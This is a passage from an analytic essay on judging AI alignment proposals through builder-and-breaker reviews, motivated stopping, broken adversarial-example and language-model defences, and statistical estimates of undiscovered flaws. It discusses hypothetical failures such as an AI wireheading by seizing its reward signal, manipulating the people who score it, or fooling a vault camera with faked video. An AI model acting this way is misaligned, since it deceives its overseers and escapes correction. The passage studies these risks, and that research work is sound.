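Christiano and colleagues could reply that the selection effect doesn't matter for their purpose. They want a training strategy that works in every possible case, so one case in which a scheme fails is enough to reject it, "regardless of how likely that is". The length of a search affects how probable it is that a scheme is flawed, but their standard doesn't depend on that probability. Similarly, an engineer can design a bridge to survive a thousand-year flood without predicting one, and it makes no difference whether the engineer took a minute or a month to think of the flood.

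This is a good reply from a builder deciding what to design next, but it doesn't help someone who uses the same stories to judge how likely AI systems are to go wrong.

Even for the builder, the reply doesn't deal with spurious stories. The worst-case standard lets a breaker ignore how probable a case is, but the case must still be possible. A story with a hidden contradiction describes no possible case, and a long search produces more of these stories, which reviewers may not catch.

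People also disagree about what counts as possible. A commenter on *My research methodology* pointed out that, depending on how strictly "plausible" is defined, Christiano's method could count anything from every failure that logic and physics allow to only the likely ones. Christiano agreed that there is a spectrum and saw no need to draw a firm line. He was content for the most plausible remaining story to become less plausible over time, until it was obviously implausible.

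### Why hold a scheme to the worst case?

Christiano and colleagues fear that a strategy that works for human-level AI could break down soon after AI passes that level, before anyone has time to develop another. A method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people might fail very quickly once the systems can do so, and researchers might get no clear warning. A strategy that works at any level of capability would remove this fear.

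Their other reasons are about how research gets done. They can examine many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. They can work with simple cases like the Bayes nets, since a strategy that works in every case must also work in those. They can also study failures that the models of 2021 were too weak to show. *My research methodology* adds that researchers who have considered a wide range of failures don't need to know what future AI will look like.

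*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues that people often conflate several distinct reasons for assuming that whatever could go wrong will. This can mislead readers of failure stories. A researcher who assumes the worst because failure would be catastrophic presumably thinks that failure has some real chance of happening. But a researcher may assume the worst only because it makes the problem easier to think about. A commenter on the post described it as the second-simplest assumption, after assuming that the problem never comes up. Someone who adopts it for that reason hasn't expressed any view about how likely the failure is.

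The Alignment Research Center's current plans show how a story can guide a design without being a forecast. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. If someone scrambled a model's weights like this, nobody could feasibly work out its structure by examining the finished model. One of the center's researchers explains that they plan to get around this by watching the model during training and noting each new structure as it forms. This might be a sensible precaution even to someone who doesn't believe that ordinary training scrambles weights.

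Christiano kept his forecasts separate from his failure stories. He rejected schemes that failed in the worst case, while thinking that cruder methods had a fair chance of being good enough. He thought the kind of failure in his story about human feedback was "pretty likely eventually", but far from certain, and that it might take a long time. That was enough for him to keep looking for a better algorithm. In the comments on *My research methodology*, he told a more pessimistic critic that much of their disagreement about the odds came from his belief that "winging it" might work for quite a while. He thought early AI systems could have changed the situation completely by then.

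### Wireheading

An agent is *wireheading* when it seizes control of its own reward signal, for instance by altering the computer that records its score. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski writes that he could easily forgive someone who read a lot of alignment research and concluded that researchers are confident this will happen. That reader has mistaken a breaker's objection for a prediction. The breaker claims only that reward signals can't rule out wireheading, because an agent that cares about its task can behave identically in training to one that cares about its score, like the two reporters in the SmartVault.

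Demski also considers a plan that works only if the agent *does* wirehead. For example, a builder might hope the agent would seize its reward signal and then leave everyone alone. The breaker would then ask what happens if the agent doesn't wirehead. Demski thinks this plan is about as doomed as one that assumes agents never wirehead. A breaker can raise both objections because they apply to different plans, whereas a forecaster who predicted both wireheading and its absence would be contradicting themselves. Alex Turner asked whether the two failures were equally probable, but the breaker doesn't have to answer that under the worst-case standard.

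The objection is useful to builders even if wireheading never happens. An agent normally gets feedback only on the situation it is in, so nothing it experiences contradicts the idea that value is whatever the reward circuit outputs. Demski describes a proposal from Everitt and colleagues to give the agent feedback on other situations as well. People could then describe a hypothetical case in which the agent tampers with its reward, and give that case a low score. Demski's breaker replies that the agent might manipulate the people scoring these cases. This reply gives the builder a more specific problem to solve without anyone having to estimate a probability.

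### Ten coins or a billion

Demski thinks builders and breakers can also play without the worst-case standard. The builder then argues that a scheme will *probably* work, and the breaker still looks for counterexamples. If the builder thinks a counterexample is improbable, they have to state an assumption that makes it improbable.

Suppose the builder claims that at least one of several coin flips will come up heads, and the breaker replies that they could all come up tails. With ten coins, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024, which Demski suggests may be too high to accept. With billions of coins, it may be too low to worry about.

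The builder assumes that the coins are fair and land independently. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody supplied coins with tails on both sides, the chance of all tails is at least one in a million, however many coins there are. A builder who claims that a scheme is safe because a hundred separate safeguards would all have to fail relies on a similar assumption, so a good breaker will look for something that could make them all fail together.

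Demski adds that an improbable counterexample can still be a bad sign if the breaker could obviously describe many others like it. Suppose the SmartVault's camera has a hundred possible vulnerabilities, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being real. A builder could fairly call any one of them unlikely, but the chance that at least one is real is 63 per cent.

The history of the search therefore matters again in the probabilistic game. If a breaker thinks of an unlikely failure within ten minutes, there are probably many more like it, but a breaker who finds only one after months of varied attempts has less reason to expect others. Under the worst-case standard, the builder has to deal with the failure either way.

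The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now hopes to estimate the probability that a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. But it also wants the estimator to stay reliable when training has optimised the model to look good, so the plan still involves worst-case thinking.

### Can a breaker drive builders into a corner?

Turner was the commenter who complained that the game pushes researchers into a tiny, contorted part of the space of solutions. He thought the simple scheme in his diamond example might work because he conjectured that a network that had first learned by imitating data wouldn't represent its own training process in detail. If the first rewards strengthened the parts of the network that recognise diamonds, those parts would soon earn the reward on their own. Training would then put little pressure on the network to develop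 a part aimed at the reward process itself.

He admitted that this argument might fail, but he objected to giving up on the scheme over that doubt, since experiments could reduce it. Researchers could take an agent that had learned by imitation, find the concepts that drive its decisions, and see which of them the rewards strengthen. Someone choosing a scheme tomorrow would have to use today's probability estimates, but a researcher with more time can try to improve them first.

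The worst-case standard could favour the worse of two schemes. Suppose breakers name five dangers for a simple scheme, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of being real, so that the scheme has a 33 per cent chance of avoiding them all. The builder replaces it with an elaborate scheme that rules out all five but has only a 10 per cent chance of working, because its extra parts are hard to get right. The standard favours the elaborate scheme until someone finds a failure story for it too. Neither scheme is safe enough to use, but the simple one is more promising, and testing the five dangers may be the best way to make progress.

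Demski replied that he thinks of the game as a search in which players examine the promising options more closely and return to the others when they get stuck. A counterexample should make an option look less promising without removing it for good. If the breaker exposes an assumption that an experiment can test, the builder can test it next. Demski admitted to a bias against such experiments, because he didn't see how to generalise confidently from today's systems to much more capable ones. He compared this to guessing what the land looks like beyond the next hill by checking things on this side.

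Turner then sketched a round of the kind of game he thought would be productive. The breaker suggests that the agent might wirehead, and the builder explains why the risk seems low. The breaker asks which kind of training algorithm the builder is assuming, then suggests how it could produce a wireheading agent. Turner agreed that he should be criticising the game as people usually play it, which he remembered imperfectly, and not necessarily as Demski plays it. He and Demski continued to disagree about whether the argument for wireheading was any good.

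Demski's defence works better for the probabilistic game than for the worst-case one. Turner argued that early training would *probably* favour diamonds. That isn't enough under the worst-case standard, and an experiment on one network doesn't show that every possible network would turn out the same way. But Christiano lets himself add explicit assumptions, and an experiment could support one of them. A builder who never adds any, perhaps because it feels like cheating, could easily end up in Turner's position.

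### A record of broken schemes

A commenter took the argument against every loss function as an explanation of why alignment is hard, and someone replied that the argument was bogus. The commenter had turned an objection about what training can't rule out into a claim about how hard the problem is.

People can also use a whole series of reviews as evidence for a forecast. They might say that researchers have proposed twenty schemes and breakers have broken all twenty, so alignment must be very hard. Even if each failure story was a good design constraint, the strength of this evidence depends on how often the same breakers would have found failure stories for schemes that work.

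Suppose the breakers would break 95 per cent of sound schemes, meaning schemes that would work in practice. If all twenty schemes were sound, and the breakers' results were independent, they would break all twenty with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If all twenty were flawed, that probability would be at most 100 per cent, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.95²⁰, or about 2.8. A reader who started at even odds between these two cases should therefore end up no more than 74 per cent confident that the schemes were all flawed.

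Few people think every proposal is sound, so it is more realistic to compare a world where no proposals are sound with one where half are. The table gives the highest possible ratio for each comparison.

| Share of sound schemes that breakers would break | All 20 flawed, compared with all 20 sound | No proposals sound, compared with half sound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1,000,000 | 315 |
| 80% | 87 | 8.2 |
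| 90% | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The record is strong evidence that alignment is hard if breakers would break only half of all sound schemes, but weak evidence if they would break 95 per cent. Nobody knows the true figure, but the worst-case standard is a reason to expect a high one. A scheme can work in the actual world and fail in some other possible world, and the standard allows a breaker to reject it for that failure. Breakers could therefore break 95 per cent of the schemes that would work in practice, even if every story they told were valid.

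A longer record of broken schemes helps less than it would if the breaks were independent. If breakers had an independent 95 per cent chance of breaking each sound scheme, 197 broken proposals would give a ratio of up to about 24,000. But the counterexamples in ARC's contest often relied on the same assumptions. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the breakers' method would defeat every scheme, sound or not, the ratio can't exceed 10, however many schemes they break.

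The rules also make the breaker's perfect record less surprising. A builder proposes a new scheme only after the breaker has defeated the last one, so as long as the game continues, every earlier scheme has failed. This would be true even if the next proposal were going to succeed. Only the length of the record can be evidence that alignment is hard, because the game would probably have ended sooner if many schemes were sound and breakers didn't reject sound ones.

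The schemes in the record may also differ from the ones people would eventually use. In the comments on *My research methodology*, someone observed that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet a person could reliably make money by betting that newly finished bridges will stay up. Another commenter replied that this depends on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that stands, which nobody could yet do for AI. The reply is fair, but it rests on the lack of a known solution, and twenty quick sketches that failed add little support to it.

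Christiano and colleagues broke every strategy in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, but they didn't take this as evidence that the problem was hopeless. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that it has a worst-case solution. At first they thought the core difficulty was finding any loss function that favoured the direct translator over the human simulator. By the end, several of their techniques seemed to handle the simplest version of the human simulator counterexample, and they were no longer sure whether there was a fundamental difficulty or only a series of technical problems with particular approaches.

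Christiano has a better way to argue from repeated failures. When he has many stories about how particular algorithms fail and no new ideas, he tries to combine them into one story about why alignment might be impossible, which he counts as a second kind of victory. Such a story would have to identify a single hard case and explain why every scheme fails there, including schemes nobody has proposed yet. Reviewers could then check the explanation without knowing how many schemes the breakers had gone through to find it. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues thought nobody had yet produced a counterexample that cleanly captured a difficulty of this kind.

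## Do proposers stop looking too early?

The builder of every broken scheme on such a record proposed it before finding the flaw. Stopping the search early isn't always a mistake. In the Alignment Research Center's game, a builder loses little by proposing a half-checked strategy, because a breaker will examine it next. Stopping early does more harm when somebody relies on the builder's belief that the scheme has no flaw.

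### Choosing the moment to stop

*Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* (Yudkowsky, 2007) defines *motivated stopping* as ending a search early because the current answer is welcome, and *motivated continuation* as prolonging it because the current answer is unwelcome. Yudkowsky uses the example of buying a house. In most experiments on choice, people pick from a fixed set of options, but a buyer has to find houses, decide which to visit next, and decide when to stop looking. Even a buyer who judges every house fairly can stop too early or too late.

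A commenter on the essay gave a favourite example of motivated stopping. In 1901 the mathematician Mario Lazzarini reported estimating π by dropping a needle onto a surface ruled with parallel lines, since the share of drops that cross a line depends on π. His needle was five-sixths as long as the gap between the lines, so 113 crossings in 213 drops would give 355/113, which matches π to six decimal places. Lazzarini reported 1,808 crossings in 3,408 drops, exactly sixteen times those numbers. The commenter suspects that he worked in batches and stopped when the total came out right. If he had fixed the number of drops at 3,408 in advance, his chance of getting exactly this answer would have been about 1.4 per cent. If he had checked after every 213 drops and stopped when the answer appeared, his chance of getting it by the sixteenth batch would have been nearly 30 per cent, even if every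 drop was genuine.

Skipping the best test is worse than stopping at a lucky moment. In the search model, ten attempts that find nothing count as the same evidence whatever made the builder stop, but only if the attempts they skipped were no better than the ones they made. Yudkowsky writes that motivated stopping appears "wherever you have an argument whose obvious counterargument you would rather not see". That counterargument is the best test available. Suppose nine tests each have a 5 per cent chance of exposing a real flaw, and a tenth has a 50 per cent chance. If all ten find nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.32. A report that nine tests found nothing sounds almost as good, but if the builder skipped the strong test, the ratio is 0.63.

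Yudkowsky's example of motivated continuation is R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, who insisted that nobody had shown that smoking causes lung cancer. Fisher suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get the disease. He was a smoker and a paid consultant to tobacco firms, and Yudkowsky suspects that this gave him a hidden motive to find the existing evidence insufficient. His motive doesn't refute the gene hypothesis, but there was a simple way to test how plausible it was. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues pointed out that smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so a gene that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

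Builders and breakers can both stop checking too early or keep checking too long. A builder who has found no flaw may stop looking, but on hearing a failure story may ask for more detail, then for an experiment, then for an experiment on a model that nobody has built yet. A breaker who has found nothing in ten attempts may continue to fifty, then stop checking as soon as a story sounds right. Christiano's limit on how often he asks for more detail prevents endless requests, but a breaker who wants a story to survive can set the limit low.

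Yudkowsky suspects motivated stopping when somebody has reached a comfortable conclusion but could still get more evidence quickly and easily, for example by thinking for five minutes by the clock. He suspects motivated continuation when somebody dislikes where the evidence is pointing and asks for more that would take a lot of time and resources to get. The first sign also works well in alignment, but the second is less reliable there, because sometimes the only evidence that could settle a question about a more capable model does take a lot of time and resources.

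### "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?"

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich explains such behaviour by the standard of evidence people apply. *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002) describes people who like a claim as asking "Can I believe this?" and people who dislike it as asking "Must I believe this?" Almost any claim has something in its favour, and almost any evidence has some weakness. An alignment scheme on paper usually has an argument for it and an objection to it, so a builder and a breaker who read the same pages can each find support for their own view.

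Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested whether the standard affects how long people look. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* reprints the psychologist Dan Gilbert's account of their 1992 experiments. Participants put saliva on a strip of paper that supposedly tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The researchers told some participants that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they didn't. It was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People for whom an unchanged strip was bad news watched it much longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

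In another experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards, one at a time, that contained unflattering information about the student. Participants who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked the student kept going, apparently hoping for something better.

These experiments show that people stop at different points for welcome and unwelcome answers, but not which group stopped at the wrong point. Somebody who feels healthy has some reason to doubt a test that reports a rare deficiency, and missing a real illness may be worse than waiting another minute. A builder can similarly defend doubting an objection that contradicts a year of careful work. This defence is weaker for the student, since liking somebody is hardly evidence about their intelligence.

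People also tend to choose information that supports their views. In 2009 William Hart and colleagues combined 91 studies, with nearly 8,000 participants, in which people chose between information that supported their views and information that challenged them. The odds of choosing supporting information were 1.92 times what they would have been without a preference, so people offered equal amounts of both would choose it about 66% of the time. The preference reversed when the challenging information would help people achieve a goal. A builder who expects a breaker to attack the scheme next week may therefore look for flaws willingly, while one who is about to ask for funding may not.

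Expertise doesn't seem to protect proposers much from stopping too early. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, told people to set their feelings aside and judge arguments about gun control and affirmative action objectively. Those with the strongest views and the most knowledge spent roughly a quarter to a half longer on arguments they disagreed with, and used most of the extra time to find fault with them. Politics probably brings out this behaviour more than a technical review does. But proposers also have strong views about their own schemes and know a great deal about them, and that knowledge makes it easier to answer an objection without taking it seriously.

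### When it helps to want a claim to be false

Dawson and colleagues also found a case in which an unwelcome claim made people reason better. They used the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards people must turn over to test a rule. If the rule is "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other", and the cards show E, K, 4 and 7, the right choices are E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose E but forget the 7, and many turn over the 4, which can't refute the rule. Usually only about 20 per cent of people get it right.

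The researchers used a questionnaire to class 44 students as high or low in "emotional lability". They then asked each student to test a claim that everyone in one class had died early, using cards that represented people in a supposed study. For some students the claim was about their own class, and for others it was about the opposite class. Of the 24 students whose own class was said to die early, 11 (46 per cent) chose the right two cards, compared with 2 of the 20 others (10 per cent). The groups were small, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but a second experiment with an insulting stereotype gave a similar result.

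A general wish to get the answer right didn't have this effect. According to Dawson and colleagues, participants offered money in earlier studies were motivated but mostly still failed. Telling people to try to falsify the rule helped a little, and also giving them a reason to suspect it raised the success rate to about 35 per cent in one study. A builder who wants the scheme to be safe may therefore test it much as the students without a threat tested their rule, by checking cases where it ought to work. A breaker who wants it to fail is more likely to think of a case that could refute it, which is one argument for having someone other than the builder look for failures.

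The same wish makes the breaker a poor judge of the builder's reply, because the breaker now asks "Must I believe this?" about every defence. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990) that people can reach the conclusions they want only to the extent that they can construct reasonable-seeming justifications for them. This constrains both builder and breaker less when they are arguing about a model that nobody can run yet.

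### Causes missing from the diagram

A search can also end early because the searcher doesn't notice what is missing. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the possible causes of a car failing to start, known as a fault tree. The full version had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

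People who saw the full tree gave 7.8 per cent to "all other problems" and a combined 39 per cent to the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Other participants saw a tree without those three branches. They should have given about 47 per cent to "all other problems", which now included the missing causes, but they gave it 14 per cent. Experienced mechanics also gave the missing causes too little weight.

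Participants had no reason to want the battery to be at fault. They may have trusted whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important, which is usually a reasonable assumption. Builders draw their own diagrams, so they don't have that excuse. If a builder lists five ways a scheme could fail, answers each one, and then puts the chance of any other failure at a few per cent, that last figure deserves the most distrust.

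### Defences that their designers had tested

Research on image classifiers provides the clearest record of proposers who stopped looking for failures too early. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a classifier mislabels it. From about 2014, many researchers proposed defences, tested them against known attacks, and reported that the defended classifiers still labelled most of the altered images correctly.

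*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. Their designers had claimed that all nine held up against an attacker who knew everything about the classifier. Seven relied on an effect that made them look stronger than they were. New attacks broke one of the seven partly and the other six completely, so that those six classifiers labelled between 0 and 9 per cent of images correctly.

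The effect explains how a careful builder could be fooled. The usual attack has four steps:

1. Calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's error. These numbers are the gradient.
2. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error.
3. Repeat until the classifier gives a wrong label or the total change becomes too large.
4. If the label is still right, count the image as one that the defence protected.

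Suppose a defence first rounds every pixel to one of a few values. A tiny change in a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. The attack fails, and the builder counts this as a success for the defence. But the harmful images still exist, and an attacker can find them by calculating the gradient as if the rounding weren't there.

Athalye and colleagues listed symptoms the builders could have looked for. An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step. An attacker who can see inside the classifier should do at least as well as one who can't. An attacker who may change the image without limit should always succeed. When a defence violates any of these expectations, the attack is probably broken, and its failure is no evidence that the defence works. The checks take little effort, so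 skipping them fits Yudkowsky's sign of motivated stopping, though the builders may not have known about them.

Only the most modest claim survived. It concerned adversarial training, one of the nine defences, which trains the classifier on the altered images themselves. Its designers had claimed that the classifier kept some of its accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't refute this. They measured about 47 per cent accuracy, far below what the classifier achieved on ordinary images.

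Builders then learned to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen more defences from leading conferences. The designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks and still believed that they worked, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen. The designers had stopped too soon even though they knew that earlier builders had done the same, and knew roughly what those builders should have tried. Defences for language models have had a similar history. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past twelve of them, most with a success rate above 90 per cent, although the original papers mostly reported rates near zero.

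Spurious failure stories can't explain these results, because anyone can test an attack by feeding its altered inputs to the model. Carlini worked on all three re-tests, so the record depends heavily on one unusually good breaker. An average outsider might not have broken as many defenses, but the flaws were real.

### Which defences reach an outside tester?

Outside testers see only the defences that builders chose to publish. Builders who found a fatal flaw in their own defence presumably abandoned it, so their successful searches don't appear in this record. We therefore can't conclude from the record that builders hardly test their own work.

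Suppose 100 teams each invent a defence, ten of the defences are sound, and the teams' own tests catch 80 per cent of the flawed ones. The teams publish the ten sound defences and the 18 flawed ones their tests missed. An outsider who finds every flaw will break 18 of these 28, or 64 per cent. If only two of the 100 had been sound, the outsider would break about 91 per cent, even though the teams' tests caught the same share of flawed defences. A high share of broken defences can therefore mean that proposers stop looking too early, that good defences are rare, or both.

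Publication can make this worse, because conferences prefer impressive results and a weak test makes a defence look better than a strong test would. If two teams have equally poor defences, the team with the weaker test is more likely to get published. The outsiders also choose which published defences to examine. The 2018 re-test limited this problem by covering nearly all the defences of one kind from one conference, though it left out those with a mathematical proof. The 2020 testers chose their thirteen defences partly to cover a variety of approaches, so "thirteen out of thirteen" isn't an estimate of how many published defences would fail.

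The list of skipped checks is therefore the better evidence for early stopping. In 2018 the outsiders could point to tests that would have taken the builders little time and would have revealed signs of trouble. This evidence is about how the builders searched, and it doesn't depend on how many sound defences exist.

The share of classifier defences that broke is a poor guide to the share of alignment schemes that would, because one difference between the two cases suggests that more schemes would fail and another suggests that fewer would. Designers can attack their own defence a thousand times in an afternoon, and they make a precise claim about accuracy under a stated amount of change, yet they still greatly overestimated how strong their defences were. Somebody who proposes a scheme for training systems that don't exist yet gets far less feedback, so there is more room to be wrong without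 noticing. But an attacker on a classifier deliberately searches an enormous number of images for one that fails, while many alignment failures would occur only if training happened to produce a bad model, possibly without anyone searching for one.

### Stopping at the wrong time without a motive

Someone who badly wants the right answer can still search for too long or stop too early. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) shows this in a model of a person who must choose between two irreversible actions and can first spend resources looking for evidence. Conclusive evidence arrives at random, at a steady average rate, if one state of the world holds, and never arrives if the other does. The paper's examples are a chief executive trying to show that a drug works and a theorist looking for a proof.

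A reviewer can accept or reject a scheme, and an indisputable failure story would be conclusive evidence against it. Suppose each day without such a story multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.9, and the reviewer will accept the scheme once the chance of a flaw falls to 5 per cent. A reviewer who starts at 50 per cent should stop looking after 28 days without a story.

Now suppose the reviewer can't settle on a starting probability and knows only that it lies between 20 and 80 per cent. Economists call this *ambiguity*. In the model, such a person updates every probability in the range and judges each option by whichever one makes it look worst. The trouble is that the worst one changes during the search:

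1. At the start, the reviewer mainly fears wasting weeks on a sound scheme. That fear is greatest if the chance of a flaw is 20 per cent, in which case the search should end after 15 days.
2. On day 15 the reviewer is about to accept the scheme, and now mainly fears that it is flawed. A starting chance of 80 per cent would still leave a 45 per cent chance of a flaw, so the reviewer carries on.
3. The search ends only when even the most pessimistic figure has fallen to 5 per cent, which takes 42 days.

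From outside this looks like motivated continuation, since the reviewer keeps passing the point at which they had planned to stop. The hasty stopping happens because a reviewer who foresees that they won't be able to stop later may prefer to accept the scheme now. Auster and colleagues find that if the range of probabilities is wide enough, the person stops early at random, with a small chance of stopping at each moment during a period in the middle of the search. They typically stop well before somebody with a single starting probability would. With a narrower range, only the excessive searching occurs.

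The model assumes that people judge by the worst case and foresee their own later behaviour perfectly, and few reviewers do exactly that. Still, it weakens the inference, which both sides like to make, that someone who stops searching unusually early or late is biased. A builder who accepts a scheme suspiciously soon, or a breaker who refuses to give up, may have no stake in the answer and just not know how likely a flaw was to begin with, which is the normal situation in alignment. Auster and colleagues also find that more ambiguity spreads out stopping times, so two equally honest reviewers could easily search the same scheme for very different lengths of time.

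### Which way are alignment researchers biased?

People often attribute their opponents' views on AI risk to motivated reasoning. An alignment researcher who previously studied bias in intelligence analysis thinks this explanation could apply to either side. Optimists may want to look forward to a good future. Pessimists may be attached to a theory, to friends who share it, or to seeing themselves as brave enough to face bad news. In a review, a builder may want the scheme to work, and a breaker may want to be the one who saw the problem.

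The researcher argues that small biases can add up, because people choose how to frame a question and then select, evaluate and remember evidence, and the people they trust do the same. By a rough calculation, someone who is very careful at every stage might still move from 50 per cent confidence in a belief to 58 per cent. Someone who reads both sides but keeps to a favourite framing might end up near 70 per cent. The researcher stresses that most of the inputs are guesses, and the biases may not multiply as the calculation assumes, so the general argument is more convincing than the figures.

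Framing is the hardest of these to notice. Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 5 per cent by listing six things that would all have to happen and multiplying their probabilities. Nate Soares instead listed things that would all have to go *right* to avoid one, and put the risk above 90 per cent. Both had thought about it carefully, and a researcher can make the two approaches agree only by aiming for agreement. A builder who asks what would have to go wrong and a breaker who asks what would have to go right could differ in the same way before either has looked at any evidence.

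The researcher also suspects that stopping at a comfortable point matters a great deal, because every step up to that point can be correct. Over time, people remember the conclusion better than the reasoning behind it. A builder may then remember that the scheme held up but forget which objection they had meant to look into next.

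## What does a failed search say about flaws nobody has found?

If reviewers record what they tried, who found which flaw and how often each flaw turned up, someone can later use the record to estimate what the search missed. Statisticians, biologists and software engineers have formulas for such estimates, and philosophers have a related argument about scientific theories. But the formulas assume that a search samples more or less at random, whereas reviewers choose where to look and read each other's work.

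### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs a system 300 times and it never fails. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, it would get through 300 independent runs without failing about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). At any higher rate, a clean record would be even less likely. Statisticians therefore call 1 per cent a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. For *n* runs, the bound is the rate *p* that satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When n is more than about 30, this comes to roughly

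p = 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the upper bound on its rate is 1 patient in 500.

It takes a lot of testing to get a low upper bound on the failure rate. A bound of one in a million requires three million runs without a failure. A system used a million times a day could fail 10,000 times a day and still be within the bound from 300 clean runs.

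The rule also assumes that the test runs resemble the situations the system will face in use. Suppose a tester checks 300 of the plans the SmartVault considers, chosen at random, and none of them would fool the camera. By the rule, at most about 1 per cent of the plans it considers would do so. But the vault carries out the plans whose predicted video looks good, and a plan that fakes the video may look best of all. Even if only one plan in a million fakes the video, an AI that compares millions of plans could well choose one. The same problem arises when a burglar searches for a weakness, or when the system meets a new situation that the tester didn't sample.

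The runs must also be independent. If the 300 runs are really ten tasks, each reworded thirty times, they may provide little more evidence than ten runs, and ten clean runs give a bound of 26 per cent.

If we apply the rule to a breaker's attempts instead of a system's runs, twenty attempts without a failure story give a bound of about 14 per cent on the chance that another attempt of the same kind would find one. This doesn't limit how often the scheme would fail, because a scheme could fail every time anyone used it, for a reason that no breaker understands. Even the bound on the next attempt is doubtful, because breakers who try their best ideas first are less likely to succeed on the twenty-first attempt than the bound allows for, while breakers who are still learning how the scheme works may be more likely to.

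### Two teams and their overlap

Often a search finds some flaws, the builder fixes them, and people want to know how many are left. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later catch some more. If most of the second catch is marked, there probably aren't many fish they haven't caught. This method is called *capture-recapture*. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reports that people have used it since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after reviewers have read through a piece of software.

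Suppose two teams review a scheme separately. One finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, so it seems to catch about half of the flaws. If its 10 flaws are half of the total, there are 20. The general formula is

total flaws ≈ (found by team 1 × found by team 2) ÷ found by both.

The teams have found 16 different flaws between them (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain.

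*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that the formula requires a record of which flaws each team found. If the teams merge their findings into one list of 16 flaws, nobody can calculate the estimate.

The formula assumes that one team's finding a flaw doesn't change the other team's chance of finding it. Teams with similar training and ideas will tend to find the same flaws. Suppose they have 9 in common instead of 6. The estimated total then falls to about 13. They have found 13 between them, so the search looks complete even if there are really 20 flaws and 7 remain unfound.

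The formula can also underestimate the number of flaws when two teams work independently, if some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose a scheme has 20 obvious flaws, which each team finds 80 per cent of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which each team finds 10 per cent of the time. On average, each team finds 18 flaws, 13 of which the other team also finds. Together they have found 23, and the formula gives a total of about 25, which implies that they have missed about two. They have actually missed 17, nearly all of them subtle.

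The method does err in this direction when it is used in software inspections. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam write in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that software development doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions, so it underestimates the remaining faults, and they propose correcting the estimate with a factor drawn from experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compares several versions of the method and concludes that with fewer than four inspectors, none is accurate enough and the underestimation is substantial. A review with one builder and one breaker falls well short of four inspectors. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) proposes a version that allows for correlation between inspectors' findings, but a reviewer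 of a new kind of scheme would have to guess how strong the correlation is.

The estimate can also be too high. If the second team reads the first team's list and looks for different flaws, the overlap shrinks. With an overlap of 3, the formula gives 40 flaws, and with no overlap it divides by zero. This is a realistic worry because most breakers have read earlier failure stories and get more credit for a new one than for repeating an old one.

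Spurious flaws can move the estimate either way. Suppose each team in the original example also reports four spurious flaws. If the teams have none of these in common, the lists grow to 16 and 14 while the overlap stays at 6, and the estimated number of unfound flaws rises from 4 to about 13. If both teams report the same four, the overlap rises to 10 and the estimate falls to about 2. Many of the counterexamples in ARC's contest shared a template, and breakers who work from the same template could make a search look more complete by making the same mistakes.

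Capture-recapture has nothing to offer if both teams find nothing, since the formula then reads zero times zero divided by zero.

### Flaws that turned up only once

A similar estimate works with a single pile of reports. Suppose a project has received 40 reports of flaws, many of them duplicates, and 4 of the reports describe a flaw that nobody else reported. The chance that the next report describes a new flaw is then about 4 in 40, or 10 per cent. The general formula is

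chance that the next report is new ≈ reports of flaws seen only once ÷ all reports.

To see why this works, suppose we remove one report at random. It would be new to somebody who had read the other 39 only if it was one of the 4. The next report is in roughly the same position relative to the first 40.

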